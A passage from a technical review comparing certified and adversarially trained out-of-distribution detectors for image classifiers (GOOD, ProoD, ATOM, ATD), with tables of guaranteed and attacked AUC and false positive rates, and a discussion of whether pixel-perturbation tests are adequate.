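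| In-distribution data | Version | Guarantee beats outlier exposure's adversarial AUC | Guarantee beats CEDA's adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03 | GOOD₁₀₀ | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | GOOD₈₀ | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The paper names two exceptions on MNIST. For handwritten letters (EMNIST), GOOD₁₀₀ guarantees only 3.3%, while attacks leave outlier exposure at 50.9%. For Omniglot (characters from many alphabets), the figures are 1.8% and 51.0%. On uniform noise the methods tie, with all figures rounding to 100.0%. FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) is another exception, which the paper doesn't mention. GOOD₁₀₀'s guarantee of 78.0% beats outlier exposure's 76.8% but not CEDA's 82.1%.

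Even the advantage over outlier exposure on FashionMNIST is uncertain, because the 1.2-point difference is about the size of the sampling error. The guarantee was computed on 10,000 images, and the attack was run on 1,000 of them. On SVHN, most of the margins are too large for sampling error to matter. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, GOOD₁₀₀ guarantees 97.3%, compared with 60.2% for outlier exposure under attack.

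None of the exceptions shows that GOOD is worse. On the letters, GOOD₁₀₀ scored 53.8% under attack, slightly above outlier exposure. Its true worst case could be anywhere from 3.3% to 53.8%.

Meinke and colleagues make the same kind of comparison between ProoD and the ATOM and ACET networks that they retrained on CIFAR-10, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

| OOD images | ProoD, guaranteed (%) | ATOM, attacked (%) | ACET, attacked (%) |
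|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.1 | 21.7 | 4.0 |
| SVHN | 53.3 | 24.1 | 4.6 |
| LSUN classrooms | 58.3 | 20.1 | 3.7 |
| Smooth noise | 38.2 | 73.2 | 40.2 |

ProoD is provably more robust than both on the first three datasets. On smooth noise the comparison is undecided, because ATOM's worst case could be anywhere from 0 to 73.2%. ProoD's worst case is known almost exactly, since attacks reached 38.8%.

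On CIFAR-100, the retrained ATOM network scored between 50.3% and 80.7% under attack in the main tests, well above ProoD's worst case of at most 23.1%. ATOM may be the more robust detector there, although its classification accuracy fell to 68.3%, compared with 77.2% for ProoD. Meinke and colleagues think it "not unlikely" that a more sophisticated attack would lower ATOM's figures.

### What the guarantees cost

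A guaranteed AUC of 46.1% is far better than the near-zero results of undefended detectors, but because it is below 50%, a random OOD image could still outrank a random in-distribution image more than half the time after an attack. This does happen with ProoD, whose AUC fell to 46.8% under attack.

The false positive rate is worse. The table gives it for CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the usual 95% threshold. GOOD₈₀ is the retrained version.

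| OOD images | ProoD, clean (%) | ProoD, attacked (%) | ProoD, guaranteed (%) | GOOD₈₀, clean (%) | GOOD₈₀, attacked (%) | GOOD₈₀, guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 65.1 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 9.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 | 100.0 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 100.0 |
| Smooth noise | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 19.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 |

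Meinke and colleagues say that ProoD "fails to give non-trivial guarantees" on this measure and leave stronger bounds to future work. But a better proof could not help much, because the attacks already show that ProoD's worst-case FPR is at least 98.7% on all four datasets, so it offers practically no protection against them at this threshold. GOOD₈₀'s guarantee is also trivial, but its true worst-case FPR might be far lower. An operator therefore can't use the AUC comparison to choose between the two detectors.

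The discriminator on its own has a meaningful guarantee in some cases. With the ImageNet animals as in-distribution data, it provably accepts at most 65.2% of perturbed flower pictures. However, it accepts 59.2% of unperturbed flower pictures, while the full ProoD detector accepts 18.5%.

GOOD's main drawback is lower accuracy. The retrained GOOD₈₀ classifies 87.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, GOOD's original code produced only models with less than 25% accuracy. ProoD stays within about 0.2 points of an ordinary network's accuracy, with 94.99% on CIFAR-10 and 77.16% on CIFAR-100, and its clean AUC is usually close to that of outlier exposure.

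Meinke and colleagues tried ten discriminator designs with five to eight layers and found no clear relationship between size and guaranteed AUC. The choice of auxiliary images matters more. When the researchers replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images, ProoD's clean AUC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 89.8% to 96.0%, while the guarantee fell from 46.1% to 41.9%. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and SVHN as OOD data, the same change raised the guarantee from 19.7% to 33.9%, partly because the procedure then chose a smaller shift.

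### Certified detectors at 8/255

Both GOOD and ProoD use $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on CIFAR-10, about a third of the usual radius of 8/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that at 8/255, certified defences "still cannot compete with the adversarially trained models". They give no figures for GOOD or ProoD, but Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD at 8/255 without retraining it.

These results can be compared with those of the re-attack on the released ATOM networks. That attack used a perturbation radius of 0.01, so its AUCs are also upper bounds on the worst-case AUCs at the larger radius of 8/255.

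| In-distribution data | OOD images | ProoD, guaranteed at 8/255 (%) | Released ATOM, upper bound at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 39.2 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 46.9 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 50.2 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 30.4 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 16.9 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 18.1 | 9.3 |
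| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 8.1 | 15.0 |

ProoD provably beats an adversarially trained detector in seven of the eight cases at the radius in question. It also beats the released ACET network on CIFAR-100 in all four cases. The objection that certified methods can't compete at this radius is therefore wrong as a general statement.

ATD, one of the best adversarially trained detectors, is probably more robust than ProoD, although nobody has proved it. ATD kept an AUC of 86.2% on CIFAR-10 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OOD images at 8/255, while ProoD's worst-case AUC on its four main test sets is at most 52.7%. The test images differ, and ATD's figure is only an upper bound on its worst case, but a better attack would have to lower it by more than 30 points to match ProoD's.

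The two approaches can also be combined. Meinke and colleagues attached ProoD's discriminator to a classifier that had been adversarially trained on in-distribution images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the AUC under attack was 75.6%, compared with 75.3% for the classifier alone, and the guaranteed AUC rose from 0 to 14.3%. The guarantee is low partly because the formula does not account for the classifier's own robustness. The classifier's accuracy was 87.35%.

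Newer work has not necessarily produced stronger guarantees. The median smoothing proof for ROSS (2026) covers a perturbation ball of only about 0.3/255.

### Are small pixel changes the right test?

All these guarantees concern small changes to the pixels of particular test images. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), Yoon and colleagues object that such perturbations rarely occur naturally and have little to do with what a picture shows. They instead use a generative model to create plausible outliers, and search its outputs by random sampling for those that the detector most confidently accepts as in-distribution. The search can change shapes, textures and whole objects, which is impossible within a ball of radius 0.01.

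The objection has some merit. GOOD₁₀₀ on MNIST guarantees an AUC of 99.4% on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, but only 3.3% on handwritten letters, so a proof for one kind of outlier clearly doesn't carry over to another. If a detector only has to handle unusual inputs that weren't designed to fool it, a search through varied outliers is probably more informative than any result about pixel perturbations. Lorenz and colleagues take a similar view of adaptive attacks on post-hoc detectors.

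When perturbations are small, the right answer is known, because a barely visible change won't turn an image of a house number into an image of a cat. However, a generator that searches for images the detector accepts as cats may eventually produce an actual cat, which the detector is right to accept. Somebody therefore has to check the images or restrict the generator to outliers. The result also depends on what the generator can produce.

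Searching a generator's outputs without finding an accepted outlier is also inconclusive, because the detector may be robust or the search may have missed one. One could treat the generator and the detector as a single network and use IBP to bound the score over a small box of generator inputs. But the generator would add many layers, which would probably make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

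A detector that faces real attackers must at least pass the pixel test. An attacker who can get a house number accepted by changing each pixel by two brightness levels doesn't need to search for a more natural-looking outlier.
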